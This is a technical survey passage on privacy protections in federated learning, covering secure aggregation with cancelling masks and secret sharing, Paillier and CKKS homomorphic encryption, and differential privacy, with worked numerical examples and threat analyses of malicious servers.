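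Sign-only updates are a partial exception, because they limit how far one client can move a parameter. If nine honest clients send +0.1 for some parameter and an attacker sends −10, the plain average is −0.91, which reverses the direction of training. If all ten can send only a sign, the average is (9 − 1) / 10 = +0.8, and the attacker has hardly any effect. Li and colleagues mention a study by Kerkouche and colleagues in which a federated sign-only scheme withstood privacy and security attacks better than the standard one. But the format limits only the size of a contribution, so when eight honest clients split evenly over a parameter, two attackers who send the same sign decide which way it moves.

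## What secure multiparty computation proves

With gradient subsetting, compression and dropout, the server still receives each client's update. Secure aggregation, the form of secure multiparty computation used in federated learning, reveals only their sum to the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a version designed for phones, which disconnect often and can reach one another only through the server. Many later protocols modify this version.

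### Masks that cancel

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the numbers 4, 7 and 9. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its input, and the other subtracts it from its own. Let the masks be 10 for clients 1 and 2, −3 for clients 1 and 3, and 6 for clients 2 and 3.

| Client | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 10 + (−3) | 11 |
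| 2 | 7 − 10 + 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 − (−3) − 6 | 6 |

The server adds the three messages and gets 20, the true sum, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. It cannot recover the individual inputs, because any three inputs that add up to 20 could have produced the same messages, given suitable masks. For example, inputs of 0, 0 and 20 with masks of 0, 11 and 3 would have produced them.

All these possibilities fit equally well only if the clients draw the masks uniformly from the whole range of numbers in use and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number R, as hours do on a clock. With R = 100, −3 becomes 97. Clients therefore round their updates to whole numbers before masking them. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a system that uses R = 2³² for recordings of brain activity.

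A real update has many entries, and each needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging that much random data, two clients agree on a short seed, which each expands into the same long mask with a pseudorandom generator. They obtain the seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Client 1 picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, client 2 picks a secret number b and publishes gᵇ, and both can then compute gᵃᵇ. The calculation uses a number system where cryptographers consider it infeasible to recover a from gᵃ. The server relays the published numbers but cannot derive the seed from them.

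### Repairing the sum when clients disconnect

If client 3 disconnects before sending its message, the server has 11 + 3 = 14, which still contains client 3's two masks, −3 and 6. The server needs client 3's secret key to remove them, so each client splits its key into shares at the start and sends one encrypted share to each other client.

Clients split their secrets using Shamir's secret sharing. To share the secret 5 so that any two clients can together recover it, a client draws a random line that passes through 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x, and hands out the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Two points determine the line and hence the secret, while a single point is compatible with every possible secret. To require t clients for recovery, the client uses a random polynomial of degree t − 1 instead of a line. Clients share only short keys this way, so the shares don't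 grow with the size of the model.

The server can now repair the sum, but it can also learn the input of a client whose message arrives late. Suppose client 3's message, 6, arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks −3 and 6. The server can then compute 6 − 3 + 6 = 9, which is client 3's input. A malicious server could learn any client's input this way by pretending that the client's message never came.

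Bonawitz and colleagues add a second, private mask, which each client generates from its own seed. The client splits this seed into shares for the other clients, as it does its secret key. If the private masks are 5, 8 and 2, the clients send 16, 11 and 8. For each client, the others release shares of the private seed if its message arrived, or shares of its secret key if it did not, but never both. If client 3's message is missing, the server adds 16 and 11 to get 27, then subtracts the private masks 5 and 8 to get 14. It then subtracts the pair masks involving client 3, −3 and 6, to get 11, which is the sum of the other two clients' values, 4 and 7. If client 3's message arrives late, removing its pair masks gives 8 + 3 = 11, which is its value, 9, plus a private mask that the server doesn't have.

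In full, client u with input xᵤ sends

yᵤ = xᵤ + PRG(bᵤ) + Σ_{v>u} PRG(sᵤᵥ) − Σ_{v<u} PRG(sᵤᵥ)  (mod R)

where PRG is the pseudorandom generator, bᵤ the private seed and sᵤᵥ the seed that u has in common with client v. The protocol takes four round trips between server and clients: one for the public keys, one for the shares, one for the masked updates and one for unmasking.

### The theorem and its thresholds

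Bonawitz and colleagues proved that a curious server and the clients colluding with it learn the sum of the other clients' inputs from the protocol, but nothing else they could use. Someone who knew only that sum and the colluders' own inputs could fabricate a record of everything the colluders see, and no efficient algorithm could tell it from the real one. This holds as long as fewer than t clients collude and the key agreement, encryption and pseudorandom generator are secure. If fewer than t clients send their masked updates, the server doesn't even learn the sum. Clients that collude without the server learn nothing from the protocol, whatever t is, although in federated learning they receive the new model afterwards.

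A malicious server is harder to defend against because it can tell different clients different things about who has disconnected. It could then collect shares of keys from some clients and shares of private seeds from others, and rebuild more masks than it should. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues added a fifth round trip in which every client signs the list of connected clients it received. A client releases its shares only after seeing t signatures on the list it signed.

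An honest client signs one list, while a colluding client can sign two. With n clients, of which c collude, two different lists can gather at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c signatures between them. The server needs 2t, so it fails whenever

2t > n + c

which is the condition in the theorem. With 100 clients and a server acting alone, t must be at least 51, so up to 49 clients can disconnect. If up to 33 clients may collude with the server, t must be at least 67. The protocol then survives 33 disconnections, and the sum contains the inputs of at least 67 − 33 = 34 honest clients.

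The proof of the theorem for malicious parties also idealises a hash function as perfectly random. The theorem guarantees only privacy, so a malicious client can still send malformed messages that make others abort, leaving the server with no sum.

### Why clients need a trustworthy list of keys

Because all messages pass through the server, a client cannot tell by itself whose public keys it has received. A malicious server could invent every other participant and send keys it generated itself to client 3. Client 3 would then agree on masks with these fictitious clients and give them all the shares of its secrets, which would let the server unmask client 3's update. Signatures don't help if the server also supplied the keys for checking them.

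Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume a public key infrastructure, a directory in which each party can register keys only for itself. The alternative is to trust the server to pass on the first set of keys honestly. In *Flamingo*, Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) consider that unrealistic for a long training run, since the server would have to be honest at the right moment in every round.

A directory still doesn't show that different keys belong to different people. An operator that registers thousands of fake phones with valid keys has thousands of colluding clients, and the theorem holds only if the number of colluding clients stays within its threshold. In the cross-silo setting, hospitals that know one another can check a short list of keys by telephone, so it is much easier to accept the assumption that each key belongs to a different party.

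### Splitting updates between servers

With two servers, clients don't need masks or one another's keys. Each client splits its input into two random-looking parts that add up to the input and sends one part to each server. Using R = 100 and the same three inputs:

| Client | Input | To server A | To server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31 | 73 |
| 2 | 7 | 58 | 49 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 97 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 20 | 1 | 19 |

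Each server adds up what it received, and the two totals sum to 1 + 19 = 20. Neither server learns anything about an individual input from its own column. A client can disconnect as soon as it has sent both parts, and if only one part arrives, the servers leave that client out. The upload doesn't have to double, because one part can be a short seed that the server expands.

Privacy depends on the servers not colluding, since two servers that combine their shares can read every update. If each update is split among three servers, all three would have to collude, but the sum is lost if any one of them fails. With Shamir shares that any two of the three servers can combine, the sum would survive one failure, but two colluding servers could again read every update.

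Finding independent servers is the practical obstacle. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025) write in *Armadillo* that deployments normally have a single server. An organisation that ran several servers itself could rarely isolate them from one another convincingly, and hosting them elsewhere brings considerable engineering work and operational risk.

### Communication and computation costs

With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries per update, Bonawitz and colleagues' masking protocol makes each client transfer 1.73 times as much data as sending the plain update would. Most of the increase comes from widening each entry from 16 to 26 bits so that a sum of 1,024 entries fits. The factor rises to 3.62 with 16,384 clients, because each client exchanges keys and shares with all the others, but falls to 1.98 if the update is also sixteen times as long.

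The server needs much more computation time when clients disconnect. In a test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries, it needed 4.9 seconds when everyone stayed, 181 seconds when 10% disconnected and 414 seconds when 30% did. For every missing client, the server must regenerate the mask that client shared with each remaining client. With 100 clients missing, that is 100 × 900 = 90,000 masks, plus 900 private ones.

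*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduces this overhead by letting each client exchange masks with only a few others. The masks still hide everything but the total, provided the honest clients who remain form a single connected network. If the network split into two groups, each group's masks would cancel separately and the server would learn each group's sum. With 10,000 clients, each client needs to contact only 3% of the others, even if 5% collude and 5% disconnect. The guarantee is somewhat weaker against a malicious server. Ma and colleagues calculate in the Flamingo paper that with 5,000 clients, of which 20% collude and 20% disconnect, such a server could learn the sums of two separate subsets.

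Flamingo mainly saves waiting time. A server must wait for slow clients in every round trip, and Bell and colleagues' protocol takes six round trips per sum when it has to withstand a malicious server. After a one-time setup, Flamingo takes three. The first involves all the clients in the training round, and the other two involve only a small group of clients called decryptors. The decryptors jointly hold a key that decrypts either the pair seeds or the private seed of each client. Clients derive fresh seeds for every training round from secrets they keep. The proof covers a malicious server over the whole training run, provided enough decryptors are honest and connected.

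Training a network on handwritten characters took about 40 minutes with Flamingo and roughly three and a half hours with Bell and colleagues' protocol, even though Flamingo needed more computation. Its server used 2.3 seconds of processor time to rebuild the masks for 1,000 clients, compared with 0.76 seconds for Bell and colleagues' protocol.

Other protocols reduce the client's part to a single message. Li, Lin and colleagues let clients reuse one setup for all later sums, and in Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), in *Willow*, clients report whenever they are ready, without waiting for one another. Several of these protocols rely on a mask function F that nearly preserves addition:

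F(k₁ + k₂) ≈ F(k₁) + F(k₂)

Each client masks its update with F(k), computed from a short key k, and splits k into shares for a group of helpers. Each helper adds up the shares it holds, and the server uses these totals to rebuild the sum of the keys. Applying F to that sum gives approximately the combined mask, and the server never sees an individual key. The error can be as large as the number of clients, so earlier protocols enlarged every entry of the update to make room for it, by about 10 bits for 1,000 clients.

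*NFSA* (Zhou, 2026) reduced this overhead by packing several entries into one number. It also splits each helper's share in two. The helper can compute one part from a key it already has in common with the client, and the other part goes to the server, so the server has no shares to forward. For updates of about 262,000 entries, this cut the clients' computing time by 51% to 75%.

*DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) returns to splitting the update itself, but uses a group of clients instead of extra servers. It reports a 4.6-fold speedup over the best earlier one-message protocol for 100,000 clients and 100,000 entries. For a million of each, its timing model predicts a 25-fold speedup, but every client in the group would have to download more than 12 GB per round, compared with 32 MB in the earlier protocol. A larger group would reduce the download to about 269 MB, which is still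 a lot for a phone, and the speedup to about threefold.

In the table, n is the number of clients, m the number of entries in an update and h the number of helpers. The traffic columns show only how traffic grows with these numbers.

| Protocol | Round trips per sum | Traffic per ordinary client | Traffic per helper | Server in the privacy proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues, 2017 | 4, or 5 if malicious | m + n | no helpers | curious or malicious |
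| Bell and colleagues, 2020 | 6 if malicious | m + log n | no helpers | curious or malicious, with the weaker guarantee above |
| Ma and colleagues, Flamingo, 2023 | 3 | m + h | n + h | malicious |
| Ma and colleagues, Armadillo, 2025 | 3 | m + h | n + h | curious |
| Mehmood and colleagues, DisAgg, 2026 | 3, including keys | m + h | nm, before packing | curious |

Zhou's proof also assumes that everyone follows the protocol. The speed records of 2026 therefore don't show what protection against a malicious server costs.

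All the masking protocols above expand short seeds, so their privacy holds only against attackers with limited computing power. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) drops that assumption. With 100 clients, of which 30 may collude, removing the masks takes total traffic equal to 1.43 updates, or 1.6 if 20 clients disconnect during that step. But the clients need random keys as long as 3,100 updates beforehand.

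### The sum, the model and the inputs

The theorem allows the server to learn the sum, which is sometimes enough to reveal a client's input. Suppose clients 1 and 2 in the first example collude with a curious server and t is 3. They can subtract their own inputs, 4 and 7, from the sum, 20, to get client 3's input, 9. The theorem still holds because the colluders have learned only the sum of the honest clients' inputs, and client 3 is the only honest client.

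The server can also learn one client's input by subtracting two sums. If it obtains 20 from clients 1, 2 and 3 and later 11 from clients 1 and 2, the difference of 9 is client 3's input, even though each run was secure. In ordinary training, updates change from round to round, so the subtraction gives only an approximation. It would be exact if the server repeated a round on the same updates with one client fewer. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest running the protocol again with different clients if the result is obviously malformed, so to prevent this, clients would need to refuse to submit the same update twice.

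Ali and colleagues argue in *Securing Secure Aggregation* that secure aggregation with only single-round guarantees can leak a great deal over many rounds, because different clients take part each time. Another version of their paper, *Multi-Round Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, reports that with the usual random selection of clients, individual models leak within a number of rounds proportional to the number of clients. Even a single sum over many honest clients can contain information about their data, which attackers have exploited in experiments described later.

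The theorem also does not restrict the model that the server sends out. In the Flamingo paper, Ma and colleagues describe how a malicious server can send each client a different model, chosen so that the updates of clients 1 and 2 cancel and the sum is client 3's update. Their remedy, which adds almost no overhead, is for each client to mix a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model it received into the seeds of its pair masks. If two clients received different models, their masks no longer cancel and the server gets noise. This does not help if the server sends every client the same tampered model.

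Clients may also submit false inputs. With R = 100, if client 3 enters 90 instead of 9, the total of 101 wraps around to 1. The server may notice that, but if the client enters 18, the server gets a plausible 29. Bonawitz and colleagues judged in 2017 that even one cryptographic proof that an input lies in the right range would take more resources than the whole protocol. Armadillo and some other recent protocols include such checks using fewer resources, and a later section discusses this combination.

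Masking also hides the weight each client claims. To compute a weighted average, each client can multiply its update by its number of examples and submit that number as an extra entry, so the server sees only the totals. Enthoven and Al-Ars marked secure multiparty computation with a tilde against clients that gain weight in the averaging, but a server that can't see individual claims is less likely to notice an exaggerated one.

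## What homomorphic encryption proves, and what it costs

Secure aggregation hides individual updates but reveals their sum to the server. Homomorphic encryption can hide the sum as well. Clients encrypt their updates in a form that the server can add up without decrypting, and only the key holder can read the total.

Enthoven and Al-Ars distinguish three kinds of scheme. Partially homomorphic schemes allow one operation, such as addition, any number of times. Somewhat homomorphic schemes allow several operations a limited number of times, and fully homomorphic schemes allow them any number of times. Federated averaging only needs sums, so a partially homomorphic scheme that supports addition is enough.

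### Adding numbers under encryption

The best-known additive scheme is Paillier's, from 1999. The key holder picks two large primes p and q, publishes their product n and keeps the primes secret. To encrypt a whole number m smaller than n, a client picks a random number r that has no factor in common with n and computes

c = (1 + m·n) · rⁿ  (mod n²)

Multiplying two such ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, because

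(1 + m₁n)(1 + m₂n) = 1 + (m₁ + m₂)n + m₁m₂n²

and the last term disappears modulo n². The random parts merge into (r₁r₂)ⁿ, which hides the sum as well as either part hid its own number.

Take p = 5 and q = 7, so that n = 35 and n² = 1,225, and let the three clients from the previous section encrypt 4, 7 and 9:

| Client | Number | Random r | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 88 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1,097 |
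| 3 | 9 | 4 | 709 |

The server multiplies the three ciphertexts modulo 1,225 and gets 824. The key holder raises 824 to the power of 12, the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, which turns the random part into 1. The result modulo 1,225 is 1,051 = 1 + 30·35. The 30 is 12 times the sum, modulo 35, so the sum is 20.

Real keys use an n of at least 2,048 bits. The security proof shows that if recognising n-th powers modulo n² is hard, nobody without the key can efficiently tell which of two numbers a ciphertext encrypts, even if they chose both numbers themselves. Anyone who could factor n could easily recognise those powers.

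### Lattice schemes and approximate numbers

Lattice schemes can multiply two encrypted numbers together, which Paillier's scheme cannot do. One lattice scheme, CKKS, which Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017, works on approximate decimal numbers and so suits model parameters.

A toy version shows the principle. Let all arithmetic wrap around at 1,000 and let the secret key be s = 7. To encrypt m, a client picks a random number a and a small random error e, and sends a together with

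b = 10m + e − a·s  (mod 1,000)

With a = 123 and e = 1, the number 4 becomes the pair (123, 180). With a = 456 and e = −2, the number 7 becomes (456, 876). The server adds the pairs entry by entry and gets (579, 56). The key holder computes b + a·s = 56 + 579·7 = 4,109, which wraps to 109, then divides by 10 to get 10.9 instead of 11. CKKS treats the difference as a rounding error, and real systems make it tiny by scaling by a number much larger than 10.

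In the real scheme, a, b and s are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and one ciphertext holds thousands of values. Clients can also encrypt with a public key, without knowing s. Security rests on the difficulty of Ring-LWE (ring learning with errors), the problem of recovering s from many pairs (a, b) when each contains an unknown error. The errors grow when the server multiplies ciphertexts, so the parameters limit how many multiplications it can do in a row before the ciphertext must be refreshed, which is slow.

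### Who holds the decryption key

Before an encrypted round, some party generates the keys. The server sends out the encrypted model from the last round. Each client obtains the decrypted model, trains it, and weights its update as in secure aggregation. It then encrypts the weighted update and its number of examples, and uploads both. The server adds up the ciphertexts and passes the totals to whoever can decrypt them.

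The proof covers only parties without the key, so the protection depends on who has it. Phong and colleagues gave all clients the same secret key and assumed that the server colludes with none of them. If a single client colludes, the server can read every update, including those it stored in earlier rounds. In a system where the clients are phones, the operator could get the key by registering a phone of its own. The assumption is more plausible for a few hospitals under contract, though an intruder who steals the key from one of them and has access to the server can read every hospital's updates.

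A separate key holder avoids this because the clients then have only the public key. A colluding client can give the server only its own update and the shared model. If there are only two clients, the server can still use these to work out the other client's update by subtraction. The server and the key holder must not collude, and finding an independent key holder is as hard as finding the independent servers described in the previous section.

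In the third arrangement, several clients have to cooperate to decrypt. Suppose three clients hold 2, 4 and 1, which add up to the secret key of 7, and nobody ever puts the key together. To decrypt (579, 56), each client multiplies 579 by its part of the key. Adding the results, 1,158, 2,316 and 579, to 56 gives 4,109 as before. Each client also has to add a small error to its result, or the server could divide it by 579 to recover the client's part of the key. Since this version fails if any client disconnects, practical systems use shares of the kind described earlier, so that any t clients can decrypt.

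| Who can decrypt | Server colludes with one client | Smallest collusion that exposes every update |
|---|---|---|
| Every client, with the same key | Server reads every update | Server and one client |
| A separate key holder | Server learns that client's update and the shared model | Server and key holder |
| Any t clients together, t at least 2 | Server learns that client's update and the shared model | Server and t clients |

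Enthoven and Al-Ars object that sharing keys requires clients to communicate with each other, which federated learning is meant to avoid, and that clients who join between rounds may create a new vulnerability.

A malicious server can also send the key holder client 3's ciphertext and pretend that it is the total. Nobody can tell from a ciphertext how many updates went into it, so the key holder decrypts it as usual. If the result goes back to the server, or to a client that colludes with it, the server gets client 3's update without breaking the encryption. Clients could prevent this by downloading all the ciphertexts and repeating the addition themselves, which is feasible for a few hospitals but not for thousands of phones.

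### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

CKKS has a weakness that matters whenever the server gets to see a decrypted result. In the toy example, the server holds the encrypted sum (579, 56). If it also learns that the unrounded decryption was 109, it knows that

56 + 579·s = 109  (mod 1,000)

The only solution is s = 7, the secret key. The errors were supposed to prevent this calculation, but the decrypted result includes them, so they no longer hide the key.

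Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021 that the attack works at full size, and used it to recover keys from the main open-source CKKS libraries. The original security proof remains valid because it covers only attackers who see ciphertexts but never a decryption. In federated learning, a curious server can carry out this attack if it adds up the encrypted updates and then receives the decrypted model. It can then use the recovered key to decrypt each client's update separately.

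The key holder usually remedies this by adding fresh random noise, much larger than the accumulated errors, before releasing a result. The noise reduces precision unless larger ciphertexts are used to compensate. Paillier's scheme avoids the problem because decryption returns the exact sum and no trace of the random numbers used in encryption.

### The three ratings against the server

Enthoven and Al-Ars gave homomorphic encryption a plus at all three attack points open to the server. The proof supports the plus at the point where the server sees each update, as long as the server can't get the key. The other two pluses hold only if the server never sees the decrypted model. Enthoven and Al-Ars acknowledge that this is a problem, because getting the trained model is generally the reason for training, and a server in a proper scheme has no direct access to it.

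If the operator does receive the model after each round, it can search the model for traces of training data. It can also subtract the previous round's model to get the clients' average update. The rating for a server that sees the aggregate therefore changes from a plus to a minus.

The plus for a server that chooses models and clients is wrong for a similar reason. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so a malicious server can encrypt tampered weights, such as those in Gong and colleagues' attack, and send them to a client. As long as every result stays encrypted, this can spoil the training, but the server learns nothing. Once the server can see decrypted results, it can fill a round with fake clients and one real one, and work out the real client's update from the total. The row would then be minus, plus, minus, the same as Enthoven and Al-Ars gave secure multiparty computation.

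Some federations can meet the condition. If several hospitals hire a company to run the server, the company doesn't need the model, and all three pluses are defensible against a curious server. A keyboard app can't meet the condition, because every phone has to decrypt the model to use it, and the operator, who wrote the app, needs only one phone to get a copy.

### Why dishonest clients are unaffected

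Like masking, encryption hides false numbers as well as true ones. If client 3 in the Paillier example encrypts 18 instead of 9, it sends 1,094 instead of 709, and both look like random numbers below 1,225. Encryption also hides whether a client trained on mislabelled data or exaggerated its number of examples. The server can't take a median or look for outliers among numbers it can't read. Lattice schemes can compute some of these checks under encryption, which a later section covers.

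Encryption also doesn't stop a curious client from studying the shared model, because the client receives the model in readable form. Enthoven and Al-Ars were therefore right to give homomorphic encryption four minuses on the client side.

### Time and message size

Homomorphic encryption need not make the model less accurate, because decryption returns the same average as without encryption, up to rounding. It requires more computation and communication, and the amount varies widely with how the data is divided among the parties.

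*Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a doctoral dissertation by Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel at Istanbul Technical University. Yüksel split a public dataset of about 21,800 ECGs (heart recordings) among simulated hospitals and assumed that the server's operator might try to infer private information from what the server received.

| How the hospitals' data differ | Extra computation from encryption | A 10-minute task becomes |
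|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | about 30% | 13 minutes |
| Same patients, different information | about 450% | 55 minutes |
| The most complicated arrangement | 1,200% | 130 minutes |

Accuracy stayed between about 97% and 99.9% throughout. The first row is the ordinary case, in which each client trains a complete model on its own records. The second is vertical federated learning. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank and a hospital that hold different facts about the same people. Neither has enough to train alone, so they must combine intermediate results throughout training instead of one update per round, which probably explains most of the extra overhead. Zorz notes that real hospitals have messier data and networks than simulated ones, which tends to increase overhead.

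These figures cover computation only. Message size follows from the scheme's parameters. In the example where secure aggregation made each client transfer 1.73 times as much data, there were 1,024 clients, and each update had a million 16-bit entries, or 2 MB. A Paillier ciphertext with a 2,048-bit n takes up 4,096 bits, so a client that encrypted every entry separately would have to upload 512 MB, 256 times the original.

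Packing 78 entries into each plaintext, at 26 bits per entry as in that protocol, shrinks the upload to about 6.6 MB, or 3.3 times the original. It also saves time, because the client computes rⁿ, the slow part of encryption, once per ciphertext instead of once per entry. CKKS avoids this slow step but produces larger messages. With a 100-bit modulus, each value takes 400 bits and the upload is 50 MB. If the server must not see the model, clients also have to download it encrypted, whereas with masking they download it unencrypted.

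The additions in federated averaging don't make the encrypted model grow, however many clients take part. A product of Paillier ciphertexts is still a number below n², and a sum of CKKS ciphertexts is still a pair. Enthoven and Al-Ars write that the encrypted model grows with every operation in somewhat homomorphic schemes, but that doesn't apply to these additions. Clients could also reduce the overhead by encrypting only some of the parameters, an option discussed later.

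### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, including a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Structured lattices make encryption more efficient, and CKKS uses them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, published its assessment the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack applies to "some versions of Ring- and Module-LWE". Module-LWE is a generalisation of Ring-LWE that uses several polynomials, and their number is called the rank. For polynomials of degree n and rank k, the attack takes about

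n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps on a quantum computer, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. However, CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, for which older attacks remain cheaper. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

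CIRG's assessment does not mention homomorphic encryption. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but those cover key exchange and signatures. Neither source shows that CKKS is broken or that it is unaffected.

Whether the attack weakens CKKS is worth studying, because CKKS normally uses the same family of polynomials that the attack exploits, power-of-two cyclotomic rings. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standardised schemes have degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, far too small for the attack to be useful. CKKS typically uses degrees from 4,096 to 65,536. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by raising the rank, while CKKS keeps the rank low and raises the degree, and the attack scales well with degree. But Ryan adds that the modulus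 and the size of the errors strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, and CKKS uses different values for these too. Someone would have to work out how much computation the attack would need against actual CKKS parameters.

Early reactions went further than the later evidence supports. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written before the paper came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer counted as hard for quantum computers. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later addition in which Aaronson wrote that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation needed for higher ranks.

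Switching from CKKS to Paillier would not help against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break Paillier by factoring its public modulus n with Shor's algorithm. Hospitals that encrypt updates with either scheme should consider how long the data must stay secret, because a server can store ciphertexts now and decrypt them if an attack becomes practical.

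## What differential privacy proves

Masking and encryption control who can read an update or a sum, but the trained model can also leak training data to whoever reads it. Differential privacy limits how much any result of training can reveal about one participant. The limit holds regardless of what else an attacker knows or how much computing power they have, because it comes from random noise rather than the difficulty of a mathematical problem.

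### The definition

Let M be a randomised training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them also contains one participant's data. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, use the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

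P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

For instance, E could contain every language model that completes "my PIN is" with 4921. Suppose training without Anna's phone produces such a model 1% of the time. If ε = 0.5, then e^ε is about 1.65, and training with Anna's phone produces one at most 1.65% of the time, plus δ. If ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, so the upper bound exceeds 100% and places no limit on how often this happens.

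The δ term allows for rare failures. An algorithm that publishes each participant's data with probability δ satisfies the definition even with ε = 0, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of participants.

A participant can be a single record or a whole client. McMahan and colleagues chose to protect the client, because one phone user can contribute thousands of examples and may type the same sensitive phrase many times. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* that protecting each patient's record is usually more sensible for a federation of hospitals. The same ε is a much weaker guarantee when it applies only to records, so a privacy claim is incomplete unless it specifies which unit is protected.

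### Clipping and noise

To protect whole clients, a system first scales every update down to a length of at most C:

clip(Δ) = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

With C = 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Updates shorter than C stay as they are. The system then sums the clipped updates, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of the result, and divides by the number of clients.

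Clipping matters because the noise has to cover the largest change that one client could cause. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the classical formula for a single release:

σ = C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With C = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is 4.84 and σ is about 9.7. If 1,000 clients take part, the noise in each entry of the average has a standard deviation of about 9.7 / 1,000 = 0.0097.

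This calculation compares a round that includes a client with the same round without it, so one client changes the sum by at most 1. Some authors instead compare two different updates from the same client. Two updates of length 1 can differ by 2, which doubles the noise to 19.4.

The classical formula is valid only for ε below 1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) reports that many studies used it for larger values, and shows that the noise can then be too small for the claimed guarantee. For small ε, the formula gives more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang derived an exact condition, which reduces the noise in this example to about 7.0.

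Noise of 0.0097 in every entry adds up across a large model. With a million parameters, its total length is about 0.0097 × √1,000,000 = 9.7, while the average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1. With 10,000 clients, the noise would shrink to 0.97. Training can still make progress when the noise in a round is larger than the signal, because the noise partly cancels over many rounds, but including more clients in each round helps considerably.

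### Privacy loss over many rounds

A client that takes part repeatedly gives an attacker several noisy views of its data. If every client takes part in 100 rounds, an attacker who averages the results reduces the noise by a factor of √100 = 10. To keep the overall guarantee at ε = 0.5, each round would need noise of 97 instead of 9.7.

Choosing clients at random reduces this loss, since most rounds then don't involve a given client and an attacker can't tell which ones do. McMahan and colleagues calculated the total ε for a million clients when the noise equals the clipping length:

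| Clients per round, on average | After 1 round | After 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 8.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 187 |

These figures require each client to join each round independently with the same probability, and the attacker must not know who joined, but the server in an ordinary federated system can see who joined. Uniform sampling is also impractical because phones connect when it suits their owners. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method used for Google's keyboard that adds correlated noise across rounds. Its privacy proof relies on limits on how often a device may take part instead of uniform sampling.

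### Noise at the server, at each client or in shares

The server can add the noise, each client can add enough to protect itself, or the clients can each add a small share under secure aggregation. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes the corresponding trust models as central, local and distributed. With 1,000 clients and the numbers above:

| Variant | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum | Noise in the average |
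|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | 9.7 | 0.0097 |
| Local | 9.7 | 306 | 0.31 |
| Distributed | 0.31 | 9.7 | 0.0097 |

When clients add noise independently, the total grows with the square root of the number of clients, so 1,000 clients adding 9.7 each produce 9.7 × √1,000 = 306. The noise in the local row is enough to hide the difference between a client's update and an update of zero. Many definitions of local privacy require hiding the difference between any two updates, which would double the noise.

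Central noise protects only against people who see the published models, not against the server, which receives the raw updates.

Local noise also protects against a malicious server. The proof holds for any model the server sends, including one with tampered weights, because the client clips and adds noise after training. The client must still count its own rounds, or the server could select it repeatedly until the noise averages out.

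Distributed noise is as accurate as central noise, and clients don't have to trust the server with their raw updates. Secure aggregation works on whole numbers, so the noise must be whole numbers too. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) uses a whole-number version of the Gaussian and proves that a sum of such noise is very close to the same kind of noise.

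Each client's share of the noise has to be large enough to allow for missing clients. If 300 of the 1,000 clients disconnect, the total noise falls from 9.7 to 9.7 × √0.7 = 8.1. The same happens if 300 collude with the server, since they can subtract their own shares. To guarantee 9.7 in either case, each client must add noise of 0.37 instead of 0.31. If a malicious server fills the round with fake clients and isolates one real update, only that client's small share of the noise protects it.

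| Exposed point | Central | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server chooses models and clients | no protection | protected | only if enough honest clients add noise |
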